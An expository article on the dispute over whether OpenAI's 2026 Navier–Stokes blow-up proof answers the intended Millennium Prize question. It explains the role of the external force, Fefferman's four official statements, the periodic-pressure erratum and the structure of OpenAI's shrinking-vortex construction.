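# Did OpenAI solve the intended Navier–Stokes problem? The external force in the million-dollar problem

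## What did Scientific American ask about OpenAI's proof?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes wrote them down in the nineteenth century, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about ninety years, mathematicians could not tell whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed at some moment. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer. On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a proof, produced by an internal model, that the speed can become infinite.

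Two weeks later, on 21 September, the Scientific American reporter Joseph Howlett asked in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* whether the proof answered the question mathematicians had meant. Nobody in the article doubts the proof. OpenAI had published it with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Howlett had explained on the day of the announcement, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, that such a check all but guarantees a proof is correct. The dispute is about one term in the equations, the external force, which stands for any push on the fluid from outside. OpenAI's proof needs a push of a very particular design.

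Howlett says unequivocally that the proof meets the official wording. The prize problem's text, written by the mathematician Charles Fefferman in 2000, includes an alternative, labelled C, that allows an external force. Most specialists leave that force out because they want to know whether a fluid can reach infinite speed through its own motion. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize problem is settled and that "the most important problem is unsolved." Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out the general method of building such forces with Diego Córdoba, agreed that most other groups were working without one. Córdoba defended the force, arguing that every known fluid is subject to some force. That is true, but a force such as gravity is very different from one designed in advance to make the equations break down.

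Howlett's boldest claim is that OpenAI's method can never do without the force, barring a completely new idea. The claim rests on a theorem in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026), posted on 17 September. The theorem is narrower than the article suggests. It covers solutions that, like OpenAI's, have a certain pattern of growth and an exactly axisymmetric core (one unchanged by rotation about a fixed axis), and for those it rules out a force that vanishes near the point of breakdown. It does not rule out breakdown without a force in flows built some other way, and in November two mathematicians proved that one such flow does break down without a force.

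On 8 September, within hours of the announcement, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* warned that some mathematicians might consider the problem solved only "through a loophole." It also said that few people had worried about the wording before because experts usually dropped the force, assuming that any breakdown would be the same with or without it. If that assumption had held for OpenAI's solution, the wording would hardly have mattered. Nobody knew then whether the proof could work without its force, but by the time of Howlett's second look, Constantin and colleagues had settled the question for this particular construction.

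### The equations, term by term

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The unknowns are $u(x,t)$, the velocity of the fluid at the point $x$ and time $t$, and $p(x,t)$, the pressure divided by the density. The given quantities are the viscosity $\nu$, a positive constant that measures the fluid's internal friction, the external force $f$, and the velocity at time zero. Since velocity has three components, the first equation is three equations, and the second makes four, for four unknown functions.

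The first equation is Newton's second law for a unit mass of fluid, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right. Acceleration has two terms because the fluid moves. The term $\partial_t u$ is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The transport term, $(u\cdot\nabla)u$, is the rate at which a parcel of fluid changes velocity because it moves to a place where the velocity is different. In a steady flow through a narrowing pipe, the velocity at each fixed point is constant, so $\partial_t u$ is zero. Each parcel still speeds up as it enters the narrow part, and the transport term is its entire acceleration.

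The mathematical difficulty also starts with transport, because the transport term multiplies the velocity by itself. If the velocity doubles everywhere, this term quadruples, while the viscous term only doubles.

On the right-hand side, $-\nabla p$ pushes fluid from high pressure towards low. The pressure has no law of its own here. It takes whatever values will keep the fluid incompressible, which is the content of the second equation: as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out of it. Taking the divergence of the first equation makes this explicit,

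$$-\Delta p = \nabla\cdot\big((u\cdot\nabla)u\big) - \nabla\cdot f,$$

and to solve this for the pressure at one point, one needs the velocity everywhere else at the same instant. A swimming pool serves as the illustration in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, from June 2026: a person who dives in at one end raises a buoy at the other.

The term $\nu\,\Delta u$ is viscosity. The Laplacian $\Delta u$ compares the velocity at a point with the average velocity around it, so the term pulls the velocity of each bit of fluid towards that of its neighbours. Setting $\nu$ to zero gives the Euler equations, which Leonhard Euler wrote in 1757, about a century before the full set. Even a small viscosity can matter greatly. The historical sketch in *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) includes the best-known example. Jean le Rond d'Alembert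 calculated in 1752 that a fluid without viscosity should exert no drag on a body moving through it, which is plainly false. Ludwig Prandtl explained only in 1904 how very slight friction near the body's surface produces the drag.

The remaining term is the external force $f$. Howlett uses the usual example, gravity, but uniform gravity is a poor guide to what $f$ does in this problem. It is the gradient of a function, so in a fluid of constant density that fills all of space, one can absorb it into the pressure without changing the velocity. (Constantin and colleagues use the same method to remove the gradient part of their force.) Only the part of a force that is not a gradient can affect the motion. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest forever if $f$ were zero.

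### Blow-up, and what viscosity does to it

A solution blows up, or develops a singularity, if it is smooth before some finite time $T$ but the fluid's speed grows without bound as time approaches $T$. In OpenAI's theorem, $T$ is 1 and the speed diverges at a single point in space, while the fluid's total kinetic energy stays finite and the force stays smooth throughout. The condition on the force matters because unbounded speed would be unsurprising if the force were also unbounded.

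A much simpler equation shows how a quantity can become infinite in a finite time. If $dy/dt = y$ and $y$ starts at 1, then $y = e^t$, which grows quickly but stays finite at every moment. If instead $dy/dt = y^2$, doubling $y$ quadruples its growth rate, and the solution $y = 1/(1-t)$ grows without bound as $t$ approaches 1. Friction can be added by changing the equation to $dy/dt = y^2 - cy$, where $c$ is positive. Then $y$ decays toward zero if $c$ is greater than 1, but still becomes infinite, at a later time, if $c$ is less than 1.

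In a fluid, transport acts roughly like $y^2$ and viscosity like $cy$, but their strengths also depend on the size of the swirl. For a swirl of width $\ell$ and speed $U$, the transport term is roughly $U^2/\ell$ and the viscous term roughly $\nu U/\ell^2$, so the ratio of transport to viscosity is about $U\ell/\nu$. As the swirl shrinks, viscosity therefore becomes stronger relative to transport unless the speed grows at least about as fast as $\nu/\ell$. The swirl can speed up at that rate without running out of energy, because the kinetic energy in a region of width $\ell$ is about $U^2\ell^3$, and with $U = \nu/\ell$ this is $\nu^2\ell$, which goes to zero as the swirl shrinks. Mathematicians can bound the fluid's energy, but that bound is too weak to rule out a blow-up.

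This heuristic proves nothing either way, but it helps explain why the question stayed open for so long. Jean Leray made substantial progress in 1934. According to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, he showed that a smooth flow remains smooth for at least a short while, and that a blurrier kind of solution, which follows the fluid patch by patch instead of point by point, exists for all time. He could not prove that the smooth solution lasts as long.

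Because viscosity is such an obstacle, many people planned to find a blow-up in the Euler equations first and then add viscosity back. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University described this to Scientific American as the natural path. But in February 2026, Vlad Vicol of New York University and two co-authors showed in a preprint that practically any axisymmetric blow-up of the Euler equations fails to carry over to Navier–Stokes, because viscosity keeps the speed finite. Vicol is also one of the three mathematicians who proved the September theorem about OpenAI's construction.

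A blow-up means that the equations have stopped describing the fluid, because they give an infinite speed and no real fluid can move infinitely fast. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but it consists of molecules, and describing it beyond that point would require following the individual particles, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In practice the equations would fail earlier, because they assume that the fluid is incompressible. That is a good approximation only well below the speed of sound, which in water is about 1,500 metres per second. Real water behaves as it always has, and the equations still work for people who use them at ordinary speeds and scales. Freiberger reassured readers in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (2026) that planes will not fall out of the sky and that weather forecasts are still meaningful.

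### Smooth and real analytic

The argument over OpenAI's force depends on the difference between smooth and real analytic functions. A function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order. It is real analytic if it also equals its Taylor series near each point. Constantin and colleagues impose an equivalent condition on the force, which limits how fast its derivatives may grow. Near any given point, the $n$th derivatives must stay below $M\,n!/a^n$ for some constants $M$ and $a$ that don't depend on $n$.

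Most functions with a familiar formula, such as polynomials, sines and exponentials, are both. The standard example of a function that is smooth but not analytic is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} e^{-1/x} & x > 0,\\ 0 & x \le 0.\end{cases}$$

For positive $x$, every derivative of $g$ is $e^{-1/x}$ times a polynomial in $1/x$. The first, for instance, is $e^{-1/x}/x^2$. As $x$ shrinks towards zero, $e^{-1/x}$ falls faster than any power of $1/x$ grows, so every derivative tends to zero and matches the flat part on the left. Hence $g$ is smooth even at zero. But the coefficients of its Taylor series at zero are all zero, so the series adds up to zero, while $g$ is positive for every positive $x$. For example, $g(0.1)$ is about 0.000045.

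Functions like $g$ are useful for building a force that acts in only one region of space. The product $g(x)\,g(1-x)$, for example, is positive between 0 and 1 and exactly zero everywhere else, with no corner or jump at either end. An analytic function cannot be zero on one interval and positive on another, because its values on any small interval determine it on the whole line.

OpenAI's force is zero outside a bounded region, so it cannot be analytic on all of space. Constantin and colleagues add that it also fails to be analytic near the point where the speed diverges, which is more interesting because the force has to act there. A force that is zero everywhere is analytic, so a theorem about analytic forces also covers the case with no force. That is why a result with "analytic forcing" in its title bears on the question in Scientific American.

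### Timeline, September to December 2026

- **7 September:** Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posts a proof, joint with Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force; the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, welcomes it the same night.
- **8 September:** About twelve hours later, by Quanta Magazine's count, OpenAI announces its blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, also with a smooth force.
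- **11 September:** The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) appears.
- **17 September:** Constantin and colleagues post their theorem on constructions like OpenAI's.
- **21 September:** Howlett asks in Scientific American whether OpenAI solved the wrong problem.
- **20 November:** Alpöge and Buckmaster release a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no external force, which Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes the same day.
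- **4 December:** The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) appears, two weeks after Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven prize problems.

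## What does the official prize problem ask?

The Clay Mathematics Institute publishes the official statement as Fefferman (2022), *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, which is the text from 2000 with two errata at the end. The problem fills less than two of its five pages, and the rest is mostly a survey of what mathematicians knew at the time.

Fefferman assumes that the fluid fills all of space. He asks whether, for a given initial velocity $u^\circ$ and force $f$, a suitable velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ exist for all later times. Most of the detail is in the conditions that define which initial velocities and forces are allowed and which solutions count.

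### The conditions

The initial velocity must be smooth, have zero divergence and fade quickly at large distances:

$$|\partial_x^\alpha u^\circ(x)| \le C_{\alpha K}\,(1+|x|)^{-K}\quad\text{for all }\alpha\text{ and }K. \qquad (4)$$

Here $\alpha$ stands for any combination of derivatives in space and $K$ for any power, and the constant $C_{\alpha K}$ can be different for each pair. So the velocity and all its derivatives have to shrink faster than any power of $1/|x|$ as $|x|$ grows. A swirl that fades like $e^{-|x|^2}$ qualifies, but one that fades like $1/|x|^5$ doesn't.

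The force must be smooth and fade in the same way, in time as well as in space:

$$|\partial_x^\alpha \partial_t^m f(x,t)| \le C_{\alpha m K}\,(1+|x|+t)^{-K}\quad\text{for all }\alpha, m\text{ and }K. \qquad (5)$$

Fefferman's only example of a force is gravity, which he mentions in a parenthesis. Uniform gravity fails condition (5) because it has the same strength everywhere and forever. Any other steady push fails it too. The forces in the prize problem are therefore local and temporary, like a propeller switched on and later off.

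Condition (5) still leaves a solver much freedom. The force can have any strength and shape. The constants can grow at any rate as the number of derivatives increases, so the force need not be analytic. Fefferman also does not ask where the force comes from, so a solver can choose the flow first and then work out which force would produce it.

A solution counts as physically reasonable if $u$ and $p$ are smooth for all $t \ge 0$, which is condition (6), and if

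$$\int_{\mathbb{R}^3} |u(x,t)|^2\,dx < C\quad\text{for all }t\ge 0. \qquad (7)$$

The integral is twice the kinetic energy of a fluid of density one, and the same constant must bound it at all times. This requirement is much weaker than condition (4), which would be too strict to impose at later times. Tao (2011) points out in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem* that a flow satisfying condition (4) at time zero can lose its rapid decay immediately, because pressure transmits the effect of each swirl across all of space.

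Without the energy condition, a fluid could reach infinite speed for trivial reasons. Take a fluid at rest with no force, and let $v(t)$ be any velocity that depends only on time and starts at zero. Then

$$u(x,t) = v(t), \qquad p(x,t) = -x\cdot v'(t)$$

solves the equations exactly. The whole fluid moves as one block, and a pressure that slopes from one end of space to the other drives it. If $v(t)$ has size $t/(1-t)$, the speed becomes infinite at time 1. The fluid could equally well stay at rest, so the equations don't even have a unique solution here. Condition (7) excludes the moving block because its energy is infinite as soon as it moves.

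The rapid decay in condition (4) rules out a subtler breakdown, which Tao describes as a technicality. He weakened the condition, requiring only that the initial velocity be smooth and that it and its first derivatives be square-integrable. Some initial velocities that meet this weaker condition have no smooth, finite-energy solution on any time interval, however short. Their second derivatives can behave so badly far away that the pressure does not vary smoothly in time at the start.

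Fefferman also offers periodic versions of the problem, in which the flow repeats in every unit cube. The initial velocity and the force must then be periodic, and the force must fade over time, though not in space. The solution must be smooth with a periodic velocity. The original text did not require the pressure to be periodic.

### The four statements

Write $G(u^\circ, f)$ for the claim that, with this initial velocity and this force, the equations have a smooth solution with bounded energy for all $t \ge 0$. Write $G_{\mathrm{per}}(u^\circ, f)$ for the corresponding claim about periodic flows. If $u^\circ$ and $f$ range over the admissible initial velocities and forces, the four statements are

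$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \forall u^\circ\;\; G(u^\circ, 0) \\
\text{B:}\quad & \forall u^\circ\;\; G_{\mathrm{per}}(u^\circ, 0) \\
\text{C:}\quad & \exists u^\circ\,\exists f\;\; \neg G(u^\circ, f) \\
\text{D:}\quad & \exists u^\circ\,\exists f\;\; \neg G_{\mathrm{per}}(u^\circ, f)
\end{aligned}
$$

In words:

- A: In all of space and with no force, every admissible initial velocity has a smooth solution with bounded energy that lasts forever.
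- B: With no force, every admissible periodic initial velocity has a smooth periodic solution that lasts forever.
- C: In all of space, there is at least one admissible initial velocity and force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.
- D: There is at least one admissible periodic initial velocity and force for which no smooth periodic solution lasts forever.

A proof of any one of them solves the problem. Each statement is about a fixed positive viscosity, but its value doesn't matter. If a flow $u(x,t)$ breaks down at viscosity 1, then $\sqrt{\nu}\,u(x/\sqrt{\nu},t)$ breaks down at viscosity $\nu$ at the same time.

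Statement C is about the absence of solutions, not infinite speed, so building one flow that blows up is not enough to prove it. One also has to show that no other flow with the same start and the same force stays smooth for all time. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* does this with a lemma that compares the constructed flow with a hypothetical second flow inside a ball of radius $R$. The lemma bounds the energy of their difference by a constant divided by $R$. As $R$ grows, the bound goes to zero, so the two flows agree at every time before 1. The second flow therefore also reaches infinite speed and cannot be smooth. This argument requires the second flow to have bounded energy, so condition (7) also makes the solution unique.

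### A and C can both be true

A and C look like opposites, but they aren't. The opposite of A is that some unforced flow breaks down:

$$\neg\text{A:}\quad \exists u^\circ\;\; \neg G(u^\circ,0).$$

The opposite of C is that every flow stays smooth under every admissible force:

$$\neg\text{C:}\quad \forall u^\circ\,\forall f\;\; G(u^\circ,f).$$

Because zero is an admissible force, unforced breakdown implies C, and smoothness under every force implies A. The converses don't follow by logic alone. Every unforced flow might stay smooth while some admissible force makes a flow break down, in which case A and C would both be true. They cannot both be false, because if A fails for some initial velocity, the same initial velocity with $f = 0$ proves C.

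The table lists what four possible theorems about flows in all of space would settle.

| Theorem | A | C | Proves an official statement? | Answers the unforced question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unforced flow stays smooth | true | open | yes, A | yes |
| Every flow stays smooth under every admissible force | true | false | yes, A | yes |
| Some unforced flow breaks down | false | true | yes, C | yes |
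| Some flow breaks down under an admissible force | open | true | yes, C | no |

OpenAI's theorem belongs in the last row, the only one with a "no". When OpenAI published it, A might still have been true, and proving A would also have proved an official statement.

The force also widens the choice of starting flows. According to Fefferman's survey, mathematicians knew in 2000 that A and B hold if the initial velocity is small enough in a suitable sense. An unforced breakdown therefore has to start from a fairly strong flow. C has no such restriction, and OpenAI's fluid starts at rest.

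### Why the official problem allows a force

Fefferman says he offers four statements "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". He doesn't mention the force there, but it may be part of the leeway. Someone proving smoothness can ignore forces, while someone proving breakdown can use one, which makes either task easier. If that was the intention, the force in C and D is a deliberate concession. But this is an inference from the structure of the statements, and it doesn't explain why a breakdown under a designed force would still retain the heart of the problem.

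Other parts of his text are mixed evidence. When Fefferman summarises what mathematicians knew, he writes that either A and B hold or some initial velocity leads to a finite blow-up time. That blow-up time depends on the initial velocity alone, so he seems to be thinking of a fluid with no force. But a few paragraphs later, the force appears in his definition of weak solutions (Leray's blurrier kind) and in a theorem that such solutions exist for any force that satisfies condition (5). So he may have included the force simply because the equations usually come with one.

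In September 2026, Fefferman explained another choice in the problem's wording in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. He said the fluid has no boundary because a singularity near a wall might be due to the wall, whereas "without a boundary it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff." One could object to an external force on the same grounds, but he doesn't explain why C and D allow one in either the official statement or that article.

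In the June 2026 lecture behind *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, Javier Gómez-Serrano introduced the equations with an external force but, like most specialists, stated the prize problem without it. He described the problem as deciding whether every smooth initial velocity has a solution that stays smooth forever or some smooth initial velocity leads to a singularity. This is a choice between A and its negation, which is not quite what Fefferman wrote.

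### A flaw in the periodic versions

Long before 2026, mathematicians had found a real mistake in the problem's wording that also affects the role of the force. The periodic statements originally required the velocity to be periodic, but not the pressure. The moving block of fluid has the same velocity everywhere, so its velocity is periodic, but its pressure keeps rising in one direction. The original wording therefore allowed it as a second solution for a fluid that starts at rest.

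Jormakka (2010) used explicit solutions of this kind to construct a periodic initial velocity and a force for which a smooth solution exists at first but cannot continue. This does not prove D, which requires that no smooth solution exists for all time, because when solutions aren't unique, one can break down while another continues.

A year later, Tao worked out the full effect of the mistake. He proved that if the pressure need not be periodic, the forced periodic problem is equivalent to the unforced one. His argument runs as follows:

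1. Assume that the unforced flow from a given initial velocity stays smooth. The goal is a smooth flow with the same initial velocity under a periodic force $f$. A change of frame removes the part of $f$ that is uniform in space, so the rest averages to zero over the cube.
2. Describe the fluid in an accelerating frame, in which the force becomes $f(x - wt^2, t)$ for some fixed vector $w$. The pattern of pushes now sweeps through the fluid faster and faster.
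3. Choose a very large $w$, in a direction whose path through the repeating cubes never closes up. Each bit of fluid then feels pushes in all directions in such quick succession that they nearly cancel.
4. The flow in this frame therefore stays close to the unforced flow, and a stability theorem guarantees that it is smooth too.
5. Change back to the original frame. The result is a smooth flow under the original force, but its pressure has an extra term proportional to $w\cdot x$, which isn't periodic.

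Under the original wording, then, D was the exact opposite of B, and allowing a force made no difference to the periodic problem. Tao called the missing condition a "technical loophole". Howlett's article describes a different loophole, which is the force itself.

The official statement now ends with an erratum that makes the pressure periodic. The erratum is undated, but it was probably added after August 2011, because Tao's paper from that month still uses the version without that condition. The erratum refers to condition (8), although the periodicity of the solution is condition (10). The other erratum, which corrects two signs in the definition of weak solutions, also gives a number that is off by two, so both probably use the numbering of a different printing.

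The correction separated D from the unforced problem, and OpenAI's periodic result depends on it. To prove D, OpenAI shrinks its flow to fit inside the unit cube and puts a copy in every cube. The copies never touch, so the equations still hold, and a short energy argument rules out any smooth solution with periodic pressure. The same example would fail under the original wording. Without the force, OpenAI's fluid stays at rest, so the assumption in Tao's first step is true here. His argument then gives a smooth periodic velocity under OpenAI's force, with a sloping pressure, which the original wording allowed.

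The mistake never affected C, which is set in all of space. There, a sloping pressure would set the entire fluid moving and make its energy infinite, which the bounded-energy condition forbids. Tao proved that this condition determines the pressure at almost every moment, except for an added amount that is the same everywhere in space and doesn't affect the motion.

The blogger Claes Johnson objected instead that Fefferman never mentions well-posedness, which means that a solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data (Johnson 2014, *towards solution of clay navier stokes*). He took the lack of progress as evidence that nobody could answer the question as Fefferman had put it. That conclusion is now plainly wrong. His objection was weak anyway, because the smooth solutions in the prize problem are unique and stable for as long as they last, provided the pressure is periodic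 in the periodic versions.

### How the versions relate

Tao's larger aim was to learn how much the answer depends on such choices. Andrea Bertozzi had asked him whether it matters how quickly the initial velocity falls off with distance. For unforced flows, it mostly doesn't. For example, he showed that the conjecture for all smooth initial flows with finite energy is equivalent to the conjecture for those whose first derivatives are also square-integrable, if solutions are allowed to be slightly rough in time at the first instant.

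He also connected periodic flows with flows in all of space. A sufficiently strong theorem about periodic flows would prove both A and B, but it would have to allow a force, even one that isn't smooth in time. Roughly, this is because a flow in all of space has to be cut off at the edges to fit in a periodic box. The cutoff leaves an error in the equations, which one has to treat as a force. Forces are therefore useful even for studying unforced flows.

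Tao wrote in 2011 that the argument with the accelerating frame was the only way he knew to derive smoothness with a force from smoothness without one. That argument works only if the pressure can be non-periodic. No theorem supported the common assumption that a breakdown would be the same with or without the force.

Tao's paper lists fourteen conjectures, each asserting that solutions last or stay bounded in some setting. OpenAI's theorem refutes six of them: the forced conjecture for all of space, the forced conjecture for periodic flows with the corrected pressure, and four others that would each imply one of those two. It doesn't refute any of the seven conjectures without a force. It also doesn't refute the remaining conjecture, the forced periodic one in its original wording, because Tao had proved it equivalent to the unforced version.

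## How does OpenAI's proof use the force, and does it meet the wording?

OpenAI proved statement C by starting with a flow that reaches infinite speed and calculating the force that would produce it. The hard part is making that force smooth at the moment of blow-up.

### Any flow solves the equations with some force

Take any velocity $u$ with zero divergence and any pressure $p$, and compute the residual,

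$$\mathcal R(u,p)=\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u-\nu\,\Delta u+\nabla p.$$

If the residual is zero everywhere, the flow obeys the unforced equations. If it isn't, one can call it the external force, and the flow then obeys the forced equations by definition. Anyone can write down a whirlpool that spins up to infinite speed and find a force for it this way, but that force will usually become infinite too, and the prize problem allows only smooth forces.

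For a simple example, let $W$ be a smooth swirl with zero divergence that vanishes outside a ball, and make it shrink while it speeds up. Set the viscosity to 1 and write $\tau = 1-t$ for the time left before the blow-up. The flow is

$$u(x,t)=\tau^{-1/2}\,W(y),\qquad p(x,t)=\tau^{-1}P(y),\qquad y=x/\tau^{1/2}.$$

The speed grows like $\tau^{-1/2}$ and the width shrinks like $\tau^{1/2}$. The kinetic energy is roughly the speed squared times the volume, or $\tau^{-1}\cdot\tau^{3/2}=\tau^{1/2}$, which goes to zero. The terms of the residual, however, all grow. The time derivative is about the speed divided by the time left, transport is about the speed squared divided by the width, and viscosity is about the speed divided by the width squared. Each comes to $\tau^{-3/2}$, and so does the pressure gradient. The exact force is

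$$f=\tau^{-3/2}F(y),\qquad F=\tfrac12 W+\tfrac12(y\cdot\nabla)W+(W\cdot\nabla)W-\Delta W+\nabla P.$$

With a millionth of a time unit left, the speed is a thousand times what it was at $\tau=1$, and the force is a billion times stronger.

Choosing $W$ and $P$ so that the terms cancel and $F$ is zero would solve even the unforced problem. But Nečas, Růžička and Šverák proved that no such swirl exists if the cube of its speed has a finite integral, as it does for any swirl that vanishes outside a ball. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), a two-part exposition of OpenAI's proof, includes this result in its historical notes.

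Making the force small isn't enough either. Suppose a better-chosen flow reduced it to $\tau^{10}F(y)$. The force would then go to zero at the blow-up time, but each derivative in space multiplies its size by $\tau^{-1/2}$, so the 21st derivatives would still become infinite. A force concentrated on a shrinking region like this one is smooth at the blow-up time only if it fades faster than every power of $\tau$, as $e^{-1/\tau}$ does. Mathematicians call such a function flat.

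### Forces that were too rough

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years working on blow-ups with designed forces, and Scientific American credits them with the approach that OpenAI's model used. They build a flow in layers. The existing flow amplifies a small, fine ripple until the ripple dominates. That ripple then amplifies a finer one, and so on through infinitely many layers before the blow-up time. The force makes up for the error in each layer. Since the layers become ever finer, even a small error can have large derivatives, which makes it hard to keep the force smooth.

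Their first forces were far from smooth. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026) cites their 2023 theorem for the Euler equations, in which the force belongs to the class $C^{1,1/2-\epsilon}$. Loosely speaking, such a force has slightly less than one and a half derivatives in space, while condition (5) of the prize problem requires derivatives of every order. In their 2024 work on a simpler two-dimensional model of fluid seeping through a porous medium, all the spatial derivatives of the source term stayed bounded, but the source was not smooth in time.

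In a 2026 paper with Fan Zheng, they also found a blow-up with some viscosity, though this viscosity is much weaker at small scales than the real kind. The force again has little more than one derivative in space, and its derivatives may become infinite at the blow-up time, as long as their integral over time is finite. So neither the equations nor the force would have qualified for the prize.

Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster solved the smoothness problem for the Euler equations with a force that stays smooth in space and time through the moment of blow-up. They did the same for the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid with buoyancy, and with Coiculescu they improved the porous-medium result. But the Euler equations lack the viscosity that C and D require.

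OpenAI's construction has much in common with this programme, since it also uses an existing flow to amplify finer oscillations. But in the layered constructions each ripple amplifies the next, whereas in OpenAI's, as Lei and Ren explain in their second part, a single large vortex collapses and the oscillations carry momentum that the vortex would otherwise lack.

### What OpenAI proved

Theorem 1.1 of OpenAI's paper states that for every viscosity $\nu>0$ there are a force $f$, smooth and zero outside a bounded region of space and time, a bounded region $K$ of space, and a smooth velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ for $0\le t<1$ such that

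$$\mathcal R(u,p)=f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0,\qquad u=0\ \text{ at time } 0.$$

The first condition means that the residual equals the force, so the flow obeys the forced Navier–Stokes equations.

The velocity and pressure vanish outside $K$ at all times, and

$$\sup_{0\le t<1}\int|u(x,t)|^2\,dx<\infty,\qquad \limsup_{t\to1}\,\max_x|u(x,t)|=\infty.$$

The theorem concludes that no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time with the same force and the same start from rest.

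The proof is hard to read. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), which gives the proof's length as 166 pages. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University wrote an exposition of more than 280 pages to make it accessible. They claim no original mathematics, though they introduce a simpler linear model of the vortex's core.

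### The shrinking vortex

The main flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. Near its centre, fluid spirals inward and then leaves along the axis, upwards above a dividing layer and downwards below it. The fluid spins faster as it moves inward, as a skater does when pulling in her arms, because without friction it keeps its angular momentum. Viscosity carries some of that angular momentum back outwards, but the inflow replaces it. The outflow along the axis keeps fluid from piling up in the middle, so the inflow can continue.

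OpenAI makes the radius and the length of this core shrink at slightly different rates:

$$\text{speed}\sim\tau^{-1/2-h},\qquad \text{radius}\sim\tau^{1/2},\qquad \text{length}\sim\tau^{1/2-h}.$$

Here $h$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The paper proves that a suitable value exists but doesn't specify one, and Lei and Ren keep $h$ below 1/400. The example below uses $h=0.005$ and sets all constants of proportionality to 1. The volume of the core is its radius squared times its length, $\tau^{3/2-h}$. Multiplying by the speed squared, $\tau^{-1-2h}$, gives a kinetic energy of about $\tau^{1/2-3h}$, or $\tau^{0.485}$.

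| Time left | Speed | Radius | Length | Energy of the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 10.2 | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,072 | 0.001 | 0.00107 | 0.00123 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1,150,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000115 | 0.0000015 |

The speed grows without bound while the energy of the core goes to zero. Viscosity removes energy at a rate of about $\tau^{-1/2-3h}$, which also grows without bound, but slowly enough that the total energy lost is finite.

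The core becomes an ever more slender column, but extremely slowly. With a millionth of a time unit left, the ratio of its length to its radius is only 7 per cent greater than at $\tau=1$, and the ratio grows tenfold only when $\tau$ reaches $10^{-200}$. Bouzekri (2026) makes the same point in *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations*, noting that for $h=1/100$, the upper end of the range, the factor $\tau^{-h}$ is still only about 1.41 at $\tau=10^{-15}$.

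The proof nevertheless depends on this factor. With $h=0$, the vortex would have the same rates as the simple swirl above. With $h>0$, the ratio of rotation to viscous friction grows like $\tau^{-h}$, so the fluid makes more and more turns in the time friction takes to act across the core. Friction still matters, because it stays comparable to the much slower inflow. But friction along the axis becomes weaker than friction across it by a factor $\tau^{2h}$, and the later corrections use this.

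Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, more slowly at larger distances. This outer flow solves the equations exactly and needs no force. The core and the outer flow don't fit together in the ring-shaped region between them, which OpenAI calls the annulus, and the residual there grows like $\tau^{-3/2-h}$. At $\tau=10^{-6}$ that is again about a billion, so at this stage the construction is no better than the simple swirl.

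But OpenAI chooses the vortex so that the missing force has no net effect. If $\mathcal R_\theta$ and $\mathcal R_z$ are the leading parts of the residual around the axis and along it, then at each height

$$\int_0^\infty r^2\,\mathcal R_\theta\,dr=0,\qquad \int_0^\infty r\,\mathcal R_z\,dr=0.$$

The first integral is proportional to the total torque on a thin horizontal slice of the fluid, and the second to the total push along the axis. Since both are zero, the vortex doesn't need any new momentum from outside. It only needs something to carry momentum from one radius to another, which a second motion inside the fluid can do. The required transport of angular momentum across the cylinder of radius $r$ is

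$$T_{r\theta}(r)=-\frac1{r^2}\int_0^r s^2\,\mathcal R_\theta(s)\,ds,$$

and a similar formula gives the required transport of axial momentum. Together they form the stress. The stress is zero in the core, where the leading residual vanishes, and zero again beyond the annulus, where the integral has returned to zero.

### Corrections to the leading flow

The leading vortex also leaves out some smaller effects, such as viscosity along the axis. Omitting them leaves an error that is smaller than the main terms by a factor $\tau^{2h}$. A correction to the vortex can remove this error, but it creates a new one, smaller by another factor $\tau^{2h}$. This can be repeated indefinitely. With $h=0.005$, it takes 100 corrections to reduce the error by one factor of $\tau$.

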